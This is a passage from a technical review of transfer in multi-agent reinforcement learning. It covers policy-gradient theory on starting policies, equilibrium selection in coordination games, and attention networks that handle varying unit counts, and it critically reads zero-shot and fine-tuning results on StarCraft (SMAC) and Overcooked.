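For a team that keeps training, the most useful result concerns natural policy gradient, a close relative of PPO. At each update it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ηA/(1 − γ)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here η is the step size and A is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which is by a different Agarwal from the Atari study, the theorem states that after T updates from a uniformly random policy the shortfall from the best policy is at most

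ln|A| / (ηT) + 1 / ((1 − γ)²T),

where |A| is the number of actions. A transferred team does not start from a uniform policy, but the proof covers it. The ln|A| in the first term is only a ceiling on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best policy to the starting policy, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. If the best policy always takes one particular action in a state, the divergence there is −ln p, where p is the probability that the starting policy gives to that action. The second term also shrinks if the starting policy already scores well.

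Take five agents with ten actions each, and one right action for each agent. The divergences add up across agents.

| Starting policy | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Untrained: every action has probability 0.1 | 5 ln 10 ≈ 11.5 |
| All five agents give the right action 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Four give it 0.9, one gives it 0.001 | 7.3 |
| Three give it 0.9, two give it 0.001 | 14.1 |
| The previous team, with 10% random play mixed in | 9.6 |

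A good start cuts the first term by a factor of about 22. One confidently wrong agent cancels most of that reduction, and two leave the team worse off than starting from random weights. This kind of negative transfer happens because the old policy confidently rules out the right actions. A policy that is merely uncertain in the new task can't do much worse than random weights. Because the divergence is an average over states, a team that makes this mistake in half the states and is right in the other half would still start ahead, with a divergence of about 7.3.

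The last row suggests having the agents pick a random action one time in ten when fine-tuning begins. This makes the bad start better than an untrained one, while the good start rises only from 0.5 to 1.0. Results for bandits, which are tasks with a single state, are consistent with this. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) studies a learner that assumes a limit on how far the source can differ from the target. If that limit is slightly wrong, regret (the reward lost while learning) still grows only logarithmically, with a worse constant. A badly wrong limit falls into a separate regime.

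The theorem assumes exact advantages, so the step size η can be arbitrarily large, and a large η makes the first term vanish for any starting policy. With γ = 0.99, a step size of about 0.0012 brings the untrained team's first term down to the size of the second. The starting policy matters in practice because real algorithms estimate advantages from noisy samples and have to take small steps. If one update can multiply a probability by at most 1.2, an action needs at least 13 updates to get from 0.1 to 0.9, and at least 38 from 0.001. Ordinary policy gradient depends even more on the starting policy, because its push towards an action is proportional to the action's current probability. Agarwal and colleagues note that any nearly deterministic policy has gradients close to zero, and they add a penalty on small probabilities to get a guaranteed rate.

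The theorem assumes exact advantages, but in practice a critic estimates them, and the old critic often doesn't fit the new map. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained a single agent to a medium level, then continued with the trained policy and a fresh critic. Performance fell because the untrained critic gave poor signals and the agent forgot what it had learned. Similar losses in teams partly motivated the experiments, described later, that freeze the trained policy. The theorem also assumes tabular policies, which store a separate number for every state and action. Unlike a neural network, a table doesn't generalise, and it doesn't lose plasticity as a network can after long training.

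### Conventions that hold a team back

The theorem also assumes one controller that chooses all five actions together, from 100,000 combinations. MARL agents choose separately, and the guarantee for them is weaker. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents running natural policy gradient separately reach a Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes fully cooperative tasks. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria, and some can be much worse than others.

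The two cooks from the earlier example have a habit of passing on the left, but a new counter has made that route slow. The table shows how many soups they deliver together.

| | Second cook passes left | Second cook passes right |
|---|---|---|
| First cook passes left | 5 | 0 |
| First cook passes right | 0 | 10 |

The transferred cooks each pass left 90% of the time. With such a partner, passing left earns 4.5 on average and passing right earns 1, so every update makes them more likely to pass left, and they settle at a reward of 5. Untrained cooks pass each way half the time, so passing right earns 5 on average and passing left earns 2.5. They learn to pass right and reach 10. Passing right is the better choice only when the partner does so more than a third of the time. The 10% random play that was enough for the five agents above is too little here, and the transferred cooks would need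 nearly 60% to switch to passing right.

A single controller choosing for both cooks would still find the pair of actions worth 10, but it would learn more slowly than from scratch because it starts with a divergence of 4.6 instead of 1.4. Separate learners stay at 5 however long they train, because every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient learning, as Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for independent learners that never stop exploring. They settle on the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, and more samples or a larger network do not help.

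The same mechanism can favour transfer. The climbing game, a standard test that *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) includes, gives two agents three actions each and these shared payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against a random partner, the first agent does best with A and the second with C, and together these actions give a payoff of 5. The second agent can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to B, and the first can raise it to 7 by also switching to B. After that, neither gains by changing alone. They would have to switch together to reach 11, because the payoff is −30 if only one of them switches to its action in that pair. If the agents had already learned to play C and A respectively on a source task, and did so 90% of the time, they would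 keep those actions and reach 11. In this game, training from scratch tends to end in the worse equilibrium, which agents can avoid by starting from the policies learned on the source task.

Which case applies depends on where the starting policy lies. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested policy gradient on Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation pays most but only if both players choose it. Training led to cooperation from 27% of 441 evenly spaced starting points, and a correction that accounts for how the partner will learn raised this to 42.6%. With neural networks in a divided Overcooked kitchen, though, the median return was zero for every method tested, so there is little evidence yet that the correction works at scale.

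### Why a source skill helps most when reward is rare

If the reward arrives only at the end of a long task, an untrained team may never receive it. In the earlier example of five agents with ten actions each, suppose the team is rewarded only after three correct joint actions in a row. Agents acting at random succeed on average once in 10¹⁵ attempts, while agents that each choose the right action with probability 0.9 succeed about one time in five. The trained agents can therefore start learning from the reward right away, whereas the random agents are unlikely to receive it in any realistic amount of training.

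When the reward is far from the starting state, even exact gradients can be too small for an untrained team to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each and a reward at the far end. If the policy gives the right action less than a 1/4 chance in every state, the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), or about 10⁻¹² for H = 100. With frequent rewards, such as SMAC's default rewards for damage and kills, an untrained team gets a usable signal from its first battles, so starting from a trained policy is less of an advantage.

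An old policy can help even if it performs poorly on the new task. Uchendu and colleagues let an old "guide" policy act for the first part of each episode and a learning policy finish it, then shorten the guide's part as the learner improves. They prove that simple random exploration can need a number of samples exponential in the length of the task, while a guide makes the number polynomial if it visits the states that the best policy visits, even if it chooses poor actions there. For teams, this suggests that a source task which teaches agents to get into position could be enough, even if the fighting or cooking is different. But their bound grows with the number of actions, and a single controller for five agents with ten actions each has 100,000 joint actions.

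The exponential gap also depends on comparison with a weak baseline. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that explore systematically solve the same chain in polynomial time without earlier training. When a transferred team beats a team trained from scratch with random exploration on a task with rare rewards, part of the gain could come from better exploration alone.

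## Tests of unchanged policies on new maps

There are almost no theoretical guarantees for zero-shot transfer, in which a policy runs unchanged on a different map, so the evidence for it comes from tests. Most of these tests can't use an ordinary network, because it works with only a fixed number of units. They use population-invariant networks instead, which accept any number of teammates and opponents without a change in architecture.

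### A network for any number of units

A population-invariant network treats an observation as a set of parts, one for each visible unit, instead of one long list of numbers. On the 3m map, a Marine's observation has 30 numbers, which are split into six parts of five, one for the Marine itself and one for each of its three enemies and two teammates. On 8m, the observation has 80 numbers, which are split into sixteen parts of five.

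A small learned layer turns each part into a row of, say, 64 numbers, the width used by Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation*. There is one such layer for the Marine's own part, one for enemies and one for teammates. The rows form a matrix X, and three learned weight matrices turn it into Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. The network then computes

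Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the number of entries in a row of K. Each entry of QKᵀ scores how relevant one part is to another. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives, for every part, a weighted average of information from all the parts.

| Stage | 3m | 8m |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 30 numbers | 80 numbers |
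| Parts (self + enemies + teammates) | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 8 + 7 = 16 |
| X | 6 × 64 | 16 × 64 |
| Relevance scores QKᵀ | 6 × 6 | 16 × 16 |
| Result of attention | 6 × 64 | 16 × 64 |
| Marine's own row of the result | 64 numbers | 64 numbers |
| Action scores (fixed + attacks) | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 64 × 64 each | 64 × 64 each |

The weight matrices have the same size on both maps, so a policy trained on 3m loads on 8m. The scores for moving and stopping come from the Marine's own row, which is a fixed-size summary of the battle. The score for attacking an enemy comes from that enemy's row, through one layer that all enemies share. The fourth enemy on 8m gets its score from weights trained on the three enemies in 3m, whereas with zero-padding the fourth enemy's weights would be untrained. Dead and distant enemies also get attack scores, but SMAC lists the legal actions,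 and agents such as those in *MA-JEPA* choose only from that list. The critic and the QMIX mixing network may still have the wrong size, but a zero-shot test doesn't need them.

Two papers introduced the main ideas for handling maps with different numbers of units. *Action Semantics Network* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) separated actions that affect only the agent or its surroundings, such as moving, from actions that affect one other unit, such as attacking it. Its network scores an attack on unit j as Q = M(eᵢ, eᵢⱼ), where eᵢ encodes agent i's whole observation, eᵢⱼ encodes only what the agent observes about unit j, and M is a simple function such as the inner product. Enemies of the same type can share one encoder for eᵢⱼ, so the number of possible attacks can change. However, the network was designed to speed up learning on a single map, and as published it still needs an observation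 of fixed length to compute eᵢ. *UPDeT* (2021), whose stated aim was a single architecture for tasks of different sizes, removed this limit by dividing the observation into one part per unit and applying attention over the parts. It also matched each attack to the enemy it would hit. The review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attention over units, and outputs that don't depend on the order in which the units are listed, among the principles on which recent work has converged.

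These networks accept any number of units, but not every kind of unit. Shields and unit types on 2s3z increase each part of the observation from five numbers to eight, so a policy from 3m would not load there. The *Official Implementation of UPDeT* supports only maps with Marines, so a user who wants other units has to rewrite the function that splits up the observation.

A policy that loads on a new map may still not behave sensibly. Suppose a Marine on 3m gives a wounded enemy a relevance score of 2 and the other five parts a score of 0. The wounded enemy gets a weight of e²/(e² + 5) ≈ 0.60. On 8m, with fifteen other parts, the same scores give it a weight of only 0.33. Attention also returns an average, so duplicating every part would not change the result. The summary therefore contains little direct information about how many units there are, which a team needs to know when deciding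 whether to split its fire.

### Battles with different numbers of units

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* trained agents for 1.2 million steps on 2s3z (two Stalkers and three Zealots), then tested them unchanged on 3s5z, using SMACLite, a lightweight re-creation of SMAC. The policy can play both maps because they have the same unit types. Its network adds a structured random mask to attention. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1, broadcasts it to the team, and ignores teammates with lower numbers by setting their relevance scores to −∞ before the softmax. The agent with the highest number considers only the enemies, while the agent with the lowest also takes all its teammates into account. Copies of the same network can therefore take different roles even when their situations look identical.

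| Network | Wins on 2s3z (training map) | Wins on 3s5z (unchanged policy) |
|---|---|---|
| With the structured mask | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Without the mask | 100% | 0% |
| With dropout instead of the mask | 100% | 0% |

Dropout switches off random connections in the network, so its failure suggests that noise alone isn't enough. The proposed explanation is that agents need some way to behave differently from one another, and that differences in their surroundings provide this on the training map but not reliably on a new one. Memorisation could also explain the results. Blind policies do well on 2s3z in the original SMAC, so the two networks with perfect scores may have memorised a sequence of moves, which the mask made harder to do. The table covers only one pair of maps and doesn't give the spread of results or the number of runs. It also has no result for the masked network trained on 3s5z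 from scratch, so 49.7% could be most of what this network can achieve there or only half of it.

The same paper includes a case in which transfer was worse than no training. In the XOR game, each player picks one action, and the team gets a reward only if all the picks differ. Two masked agents trained with three available actions. When a third agent joined, the team never succeeded. Random choice succeeds 22% of the time, so the jumpstart was −0.22. A team of three trained directly on the game succeeded every time. A likely reason for the failure is that the pair had learned to rely on only some of the actions, so two of the three agents always picked the same one. By contrast, policies trained with four agents on two movement tasks kept working with two to eight agents. On one of these tasks, collecting food, the mask made little difference because food kept reappearing at random places,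 which gave each agent a different situation.

Liu and colleagues trained a policy only on recorded battles from three maps (3m, 5m_vs_6m and 9m_vs_10m), then tested it on nine other Marine maps. Their method, HiSSD, learns two kinds of skill, which are codes that the network computes from an observation and uses to choose an action. One kind is common to all maps and is trained to predict what will happen next and to favour situations with high value. The other is specific to a map and is trained to differ from map to map. The table compares HiSSD with plain imitation, in which a similar attention network copies the recorded actions, and with an offline version of UPDeT. The recordings came from expert QMIX teams, and the scores are averages over five seeds, using the best policy from each run.

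| Unseen map | Imitation | Offline UPDeT | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4m | 92.1% | 33.0% | 99.2% |
| 5m | 87.1% | 33.6% | 99.2% |
| 10m | 90.5% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| 12m | 70.8% | 17.2% | 75.5% |
| 7m_vs_8m | 18.8% | 0% | 35.3% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 15.8% | 0% | 47.0% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 45.3% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 10m_vs_12m | 1.0% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 13m_vs_15m | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

HiSSD's 99.2% win rate on 4m is among the weakest evidence of transfer here. Plain imitation already wins 92.1% of battles on that map, so the skills account for at most seven points. They matter much more on 10m_vs_11m, where they nearly double the win rate. Averaged over the nine unseen maps, HiSSD won 61.2% of battles, against 46.8% for imitation and 45.8% for HiSSD without its common skills, so the common skills seem to provide most of the gain. A flexible network is not enough by itself, since UPDeT also accepts any number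 of Marines and still does far worse than imitation. UPDeT learned action values from the recordings instead of copying the actions, which may be much harder with a fixed set of data.

The low scores at the bottom of the table probably come partly from the difficulty of the target maps, not only from poor transfer. HiSSD did worse on 7m_vs_8m and 8m_vs_9m, which lie between the training maps in size, than on 10m_vs_11m, which is larger than any map it trained on. The larger map may be an easier battle, because one extra enemy matters less to a large team than to a small one. Only training a team from scratch on each map could show how much difficulty contributes.

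Learning skills gives a less reliable advantage when units are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained on 2s3z, 2s4z and 3s5z and tested on ten other combinations of Stalkers and Zealots. HiSSD won 69.2% of battles on average, compared with 60.9% for plain imitation, but on 1s5z it won only 16.7% and imitation won 45.6%. Both methods that learn skills did worse than plain imitation on some maps. Liu and colleagues suspect that cooperation between different unit types is harder to extract from a limited set of recordings.

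Each expert team trained for 2M steps, so the three source maps for the Marines required 6M training steps before any battles were recorded. If a new map also takes 2M steps from scratch, the break-even formula gives k > 3, so transfer saves training steps only from the fourth new map onward. HiSSD won more than 90% of battles on three of its nine unseen maps.

*DLM* (2026), which trains a language model on recorded play, also reports tests on unseen SMAC and SMACv2 tasks. The model won often on MMM and less often on the hardest SMACv2 tasks, and it did better on tasks closer to the training data. HiSSD's results show the same pattern, although it is easier to judge how close a task is to the training data after the test than before it.

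### New team sizes and new teammates

Another way to prepare a policy for new team sizes is to vary the size during training. *CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained teams of three to seven units and tested them with two and eight. A controller observes the whole team and periodically gives each agent a role, and the agent's policy depends on that role. One extra reward encourages each agent's role to depend on what its teammates are doing, and another encourages the roles within a team to differ. An agent can therefore change its behaviour when the team changes, even though its network stays the same.

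The test maps use either Stalkers and Zealots (sz) or Marines, Marauders and Medivacs (MMM). Medivacs are healing aircraft. AQMIX is a version of QMIX with attention, and COPA has a central "coach" that sends each agent a strategy. Scores are win rates averaged over five seeds.

| Method | 2sz | 8sz | 2MMM | 8MMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQMIX | 16.1% | 17.1% | 18.7% | 19.2% |
| COPA | 66.0% | 37.0% | 25.2% | 61.2% |
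| CORD | 69.6% | 49.1% | 28.8% | 71.3% |

CORD won the most battles on each of these maps and on eight of the twelve generalisation tests overall. Its lead over COPA on 2sz is about the size of the spread between seeds. Its larger lead over AQMIX isn't entirely due to roles, because CORD's controller gets information from the whole team during play. As Matsuyama and colleagues acknowledge, agents that must act only on their own observations can't use CORD in this form.

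An experiment on a different task, in which agents gather resources and defend a home base, separates the effect of the role rewards from that of the controller. With teams of five, one more than in training, CORD collected a reward of 183 with the role rewards and 176 without them, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. When some of the five were unfamiliar teammates supplied by the environment, the scores were 139 and 93. The role rewards helped much more with unfamiliar teammates than with a larger team alone, so these are separate problems, although a single "generalisation" score can easily combine them.

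*Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) reports one of the few such tests that include a team trained from scratch on the target. The experimenters trained a team of four with a separate policy for each agent, then copied one of those policies to every member of teams of three, four and five. The comparison teams of those sizes trained from scratch for 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 episodes respectively. The paper attributes the difference in performance to the loss of variety among the agents, and judges copying highly effective given how much training it saves. The saving depends on the target, because training the source team took 30,000 episodes, three times as many as training a team of three from scratch but fewer than training a team of five. Covering both of those sizes by copying takes 30,000 episodes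 instead of 60,000, but all the agents in each team then have the same policy.

### Varied kitchens or varied partners

In Overcooked, a trained network can usually run in a new kitchen unchanged, so a test can focus on whether its behaviour carries over. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents learn more general cooperation by practising in many kitchens with one partner or in one kitchen with many partners. Their method, CEC, uses IPPO to train a pair of agents in a new, randomly generated kitchen each time. The generator can produce about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

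The experiments compared CEC with three methods that train in a single kitchen. IPPO trains a pair of agents together. FCP trains an agent with a collection of partners saved at different stages of their training. E3T adds random actions to the partner's play and trains a network to predict what the partner will do. Each method trained for 3 billion steps with six seeds, which takes about five hours at the top speed of 10 million steps a minute. The tests then paired agents from different training runs, so that no agent could rely on a convention it had developed with its training partner.

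On the five standard Overcooked kitchens, the CEC agents scored higher on average than the single-kitchen agents, even though only the single-kitchen agents had trained on those kitchens. On 100 generated kitchens that none of the agents had trained on, FCP and E3T scored zero on every one, while CEC agents delivered soup. Training with varied partners had taught the FCP and E3T agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but only in the kitchen where they had trained.

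Counter Circuit, a kitchen where the cooks walk around a central block, makes it easy to see why ordinary self-play fails. One pair of IPPO agents learned to go clockwise and another anticlockwise, so agents from different pairs got in each other's way. The CEC agents spread their visits over more of the kitchen, mostly near the pots, ingredients and plates. A fixed habit such as "go clockwise" is less useful when the kitchen changes every time, and agents do better by reacting to the objects and their partner.

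These results are limited evidence of transfer to new maps, because every generated kitchen has the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, sometimes rotated, with the objects and cooks in new positions. Jha and colleagues excluded a generated kitchen only when its objects were in the same places as in a test kitchen. The CEC agents had therefore trained within the walls of every test kitchen, so their success shows transfer to new arrangements of objects more than to new walls. The shared walls also make the single-kitchen agents' scores of zero a more serious failure, since many of the kitchens they failed in differed from their own mainly in where the pots and plates were.

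Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the CEC agent for 100M steps on each standard kitchen, with a lower learning rate. These copies did better than the original CEC agent with unfamiliar partners in those kitchens, but worse on the 100 generated ones. Training one general agent and five fine-tuned copies took 3.5 billion steps in total, against 15 billion for five agents trained separately. Fine-tuning used one-thirtieth as many steps per kitchen as training from scratch, but this doesn't show that it is 30 times faster, because the single-kitchen agents may have stopped improving long before 3 billion steps. Their low scores with unfamiliar partners also come partly from their conventions, which more training in the same kitchen would not necessarily remove. Measuring the speed-up would require comparing learning curves for the same kitchen and test partners.

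More variety in training wasn't always better within a fixed training budget. When CEC agents also trained with E3T's randomised partners, their average score on the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Their training reward was about half that of ordinary CEC agents, and Jha and colleagues think the combination needs a larger network and longer training. Ordinary CEC was still improving after 3 billion steps. It also needed a recurrent network, whose memory lets an agent adjust to its partner during a game while its weights stay fixed.

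In the final test, 80 people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. CEC agents scored higher with them than FCP agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. The participants nevertheless rated CEC agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and the CEC agents collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents learn a general habit of getting out of a partner's way from varied kitchens, and that this habit sometimes lowers their score.

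### Reading a zero-shot score

A zero-shot score shows how much training transfer saves only when compared with a baseline, and the most useful baseline is the number of steps that a team trained from scratch needs to reach the same score. If a team trained from scratch wins half its battles on 3s5z after 500,000 steps, a transferred team that wins 49.7% has saved about 500,000 steps of training on that map. On a map where training from scratch takes 10M steps to reach 49.7%, the same score would save about 10M steps. None of the battle experiments above reports how many steps training from scratch needs to match the zero-shot score.

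High scores should also be compared with simple baselines, because some maps may be easy. On 4m, imitation came close to the best method, and a simple rule such as "shoot the nearest enemy" might also do well. Testing an untrained network and a simple scripted rule takes very little effort and shows how much of a score is possible without learning.

A win rate of zero is hard to interpret because it counts only complete victories. A team that kills fourteen of fifteen enemies in every battle before it loses has a win rate of 0%, the same as a team that never attacks. The nearly successful team would still collect reward for damage and kills, so it might need little fine-tuning. The three agents in the XOR game also scored zero, but they chose the wrong actions with high probability, and theory predicts that such policies are slow to correct. Reporting the average reward or damage alongside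 the win rate would help distinguish these cases.

Pantè and colleagues expected zero-shot transfer between SMAC maps to fail, so they evaluated their source policies only after another 10M steps of training on each test map. Even when an unchanged policy works, training it further may give better results. In *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025), a policy trained with four agents worked with other team sizes without retraining. At every larger team size, though, continuing to train a smaller team's policy gave a higher average reward than both the unchanged policy and training from scratch.

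## Experiments that compare fine-tuning with training from scratch

The tests in the last section mostly ran old policies without further training. Fine-tuning experiments can measure how much less training an old policy needs in a new environment than a policy trained from scratch. Fine-tuning does better in nearly all of these experiments, most of which use StarCraft battles. It is harder to tell how strong the teams trained from scratch were and how much training the old policies had already had.

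### MATTAR: a new map as a mixture of old ones

*Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced MATTAR, an early method for this kind of transfer. MATTAR trains one policy on three or four source maps at once. The policy uses attention over units, so it can run on maps of any size. It also receives a vector z of 32 numbers that describes the current map.

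These vectors get their meaning from a forward model, a network that predicts the next state, each agent's next observation and the reward. Each source map i has its own vector zᵢ, and a second network f, with weights θ, converts zᵢ into the weights of that map's forward model. Training adjusts θ to minimise the prediction error summed over the source maps:

Σᵢ E[ ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ ‖ô′ⱼ − o′ⱼ‖² + λ₂ (r̂ − r)² ],

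where a hat marks a prediction, j runs over the agents, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10. It might seem natural to learn the vectors at the same time. When Qin and colleagues tried this, it worked badly, mainly because the network could ignore the vectors or shrink them almost to nothing. They instead fixed the source vectors in advance as random, mutually perpendicular directions.

For a new map, they freeze θ and write the map's vector as a weighted mix of the old ones,

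z = μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂ + …, with every μᵢ ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

They then play 50,000 steps on the new map and adjust the weights μ and a map-specific output part of the forward model until the predictions fit. The policy does not change, but it receives the new z.

The learned weights are often easy to interpret. For 3s5z_vs_3s7z, 61% of the weight went to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the most similar source map. For 10m_vs_12m, 5m and 10m_vs_11m got 43% each. Qin and colleagues suggest that 5m matters because the large battle breaks up into local fights with about five Marines on each side. They leave open whether a mix of source vectors can fully describe every new map.

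The table gives zero-shot win rates, averaged over five seeds. In the third column, a vector of zeros replaces z. The last column shows UPDeT trained on a single source map, the one that gave the best result for each target.

| Unseen map | MATTAR | MATTAR with z set to zero | UPDeT, best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s4z | 99% | 20% | 98% |
| 4s7z | 73% | 1% | 29% |
| 6m_vs_7m | 76% | 40% | 82% |
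| MMM1 | 99% | 4% | 77% |
| 2s3z_vs_2s4z | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MMM6 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the task vector is indispensable. The drop from 99% to 20% on 3s4z is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test replaced the vector with zeros, an input the policy never received in training. With zeros, the policy also won only 15% of battles on 2s3z, one of its source maps, where it normally won all of them. The test shows that the trained policy relies on the vector, but a network trained without task vectors might have done well. UPDeT has no such vector and won 98% of battles on 3s4z, although its average over all possible sources was only 57%.

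### Fine-tuning MATTAR

Qin and colleagues then tested fine-tuning. They used 50,000 steps to find the vector for the new map, then kept it fixed while they trained the policy for another 2M steps. On 10m_vs_12m, the fine-tuned team reached a win rate of about 86%, against about 40% for a team trained from scratch for 2M steps. On MMM6, where the enemy has three more Marines and one more Marauder, the fine-tuned team won about 35% of battles after 0.8M steps, while the team trained from scratch won none. The fine-tuned team also solved 3s5z_vs_3s7z, which the team trained from scratch could not.

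The unchanged policy had won only 2% of battles on MMM6 and under 10% on 10m_vs_12m, so its jumpstart in win rate was close to zero. Judging it by zero-shot results alone would have meant discarding it. The old weights mainly helped the policy learn faster.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Each arm had four runs, and the four fine-tuned runs came from only two source teams with two seeds each, which is too few to show much about how the result varies between source teams. The comparison also measures only weak transfer. Policy learning in these experiments typically takes 2M steps, so the transferred team had probably already trained for at least that long on related maps, while the scratch team had 2M steps in total. The scratch team might have won far more than 40% of battles on 10m_vs_12m after 4M or 8M steps, and a test of strong transfer would have given it those steps.

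A team trained on 2s3z, 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z together won about 60% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the hardest of the three, after 2M training samples, while a team trained on that map alone won about 5%. If the new map is known in advance, adding it to the joint training may work as well as fine-tuning on it afterwards. A later experiment with a much larger model compared these two options.

### MARL-GPT: one model for three games

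Nesterova and colleagues trained a single network, MARL-GPT, to play SMACv2, Google Research Football and POGEMA. The networks in the last section split an observation into one part per unit, but MARL-GPT turns each number in the observation into its own token, a vector of 256 numbers. A number such as 0.7 could be a health value or a coordinate, so the network adds four learned labels to each token: which unit it concerns, which team that unit is on, which property it measures, and how many steps ago the agent observed it. Two health values from different units share the property label, so the network can treat them alike. For each game, experimenters have to specify by hand which labels each number gets.

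The network has about 7 million weights and learns from recordings of experts. For SMACv2 and football, the experts are IPPO policies that Nesterova and colleagues trained from scratch. For the full eleven-a-side football match, they trained one expert at each of three difficulty levels, for 20 billion steps each. For POGEMA, the expert is a planning program that sees the whole grid. The recordings hold 400 million samples from SMACv2, 100 million from football and 1 billion from POGEMA. The training loss pushes the network to copy the expert and to favour actions that a learned critic rates above average.

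On the POGEMA map types in its training data, the model completed 54% to 62% as many goals as the planning program. On two new map types, the figures were 43% for warehouses and 78% for city maps, so new layouts did not consistently lower its relative performance.

The StarCraft tests changed the team size. SMACv2 has separate tasks for the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg. The pretrained model had been trained only on teams of five, facing five or six enemies. Nesterova and colleagues fine-tuned it for 2,000 weight updates on 9 million recorded samples of ten-against-ten battles from all three races. For comparison, they trained a new model from random weights on all the five-agent tasks plus Terran ten-against-ten.

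| SMACv2 task | Pretrained, unchanged | Fine-tuned, 2,000 updates | From scratch, 3,000 updates | From scratch, 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran 10 vs 10 | 0% | 88% | 71% | 83% |
| Protoss 10 vs 10 | 0% | 81% | 62% (unseen) | 61% (unseen) |
| Zerg 10 vs 10 | 1% | 43% | 29% (unseen) | 22% (unseen) |
| Terran 7 vs 7 | 16% | 88% (unseen) | 80% (unseen) | 86% (unseen) |

Only the first row compares two models that both trained on the task. The scratch model did not train on ten-agent Protoss or Zerg battles, so its low scores there measure zero-shot transfer, while the fine-tuned model trained on both. The fine-tuned model's 20-point lead on Protoss is therefore not a gain over training from scratch. Neither model trained on seven-against-seven battles, where the fine-tuned model leads by only two points. If each score comes from 500 battles, as in the main experiments, chance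 in the battles alone could produce a gap of about four points. The two-point lead is therefore too small to mean much, and the five-point lead on Terran ten-against-ten is barely large enough.

The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in final performance, since 2,000 updates of fine-tuning matched or beat 10,000 from scratch, but it needs two corrections. The scratch model was learning six other tasks at the same time, so only part of each update concerned the ten-agent battles. The pretrained model also had to be trained in the first place. The smaller experiments generally used 10,000 updates, which took 13 hours on two H100 graphics processors, or 26 processor-hours. If the pretrained model in this test had the same, pretraining and fine-tuning together took about 31 processor-hours, against 26 for starting again with the new task included. Fine-tuning therefore saves computation for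 someone who already has the pretrained model, but not for someone who has to train it for this one task.

The larger problem is that these 2,000 updates saved no practice in the simulator, because the ten-agent recordings came from an expert that had already learned ten-agent battles from scratch. The experiment shows that a pretrained network needs less computation and fewer recordings to copy a team that can already win. Researchers without such a team for the new map still have to train one.

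The unchanged model probably scored 0% because each attack action names an enemy by number, and enemies seven to ten never appeared in the training data. Nesterova and colleagues inspected battles and report that the model often failed to attack the last remaining enemies, all of which must be killed to win. The scratch model's scores support this explanation, because it won 61% of Protoss battles after training only on ten-agent Terran battles. Linking each attack score to the enemy's own part of the observation, as the networks in the last section do, would avoid the problem.

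In a separate test, Nesterova and colleagues trained a version without any Terran recordings, then fine-tuned it with PPO on Terran five-against-five, which raised its win rate from about 40% to 80%. They could not reuse the offline critic, because it estimates the wrong quantity for PPO and deliberately undervalues actions that are rare in the recordings. They therefore froze the policy while a new critic learned from 2 million samples, then trained the policy. They show no team trained from scratch on this task, so the test does not measure a speed-up. The initial 40% may also be largely due to training on Zerg, since in another test a small model trained only on Zerg five-against-five won 47% of Terran battles, while one trained on Protoss won about 1%.

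Nesterova and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on three simple football drills, and the fine-tuned model learned faster. The model trained from scratch was a smaller network, so the pretrained weights may not account for the whole difference. They attribute the quick adaptation in football to observations, actions and player types that stay the same from drill to drill. Adaptation was slower in StarCraft, especially with unit types such as healers that had no counterpart in the training data. They say zero-shot transfer to a new game remains limited, partly because the same action number can mean entirely different things in different games.

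### Pretraining on recordings, then practising

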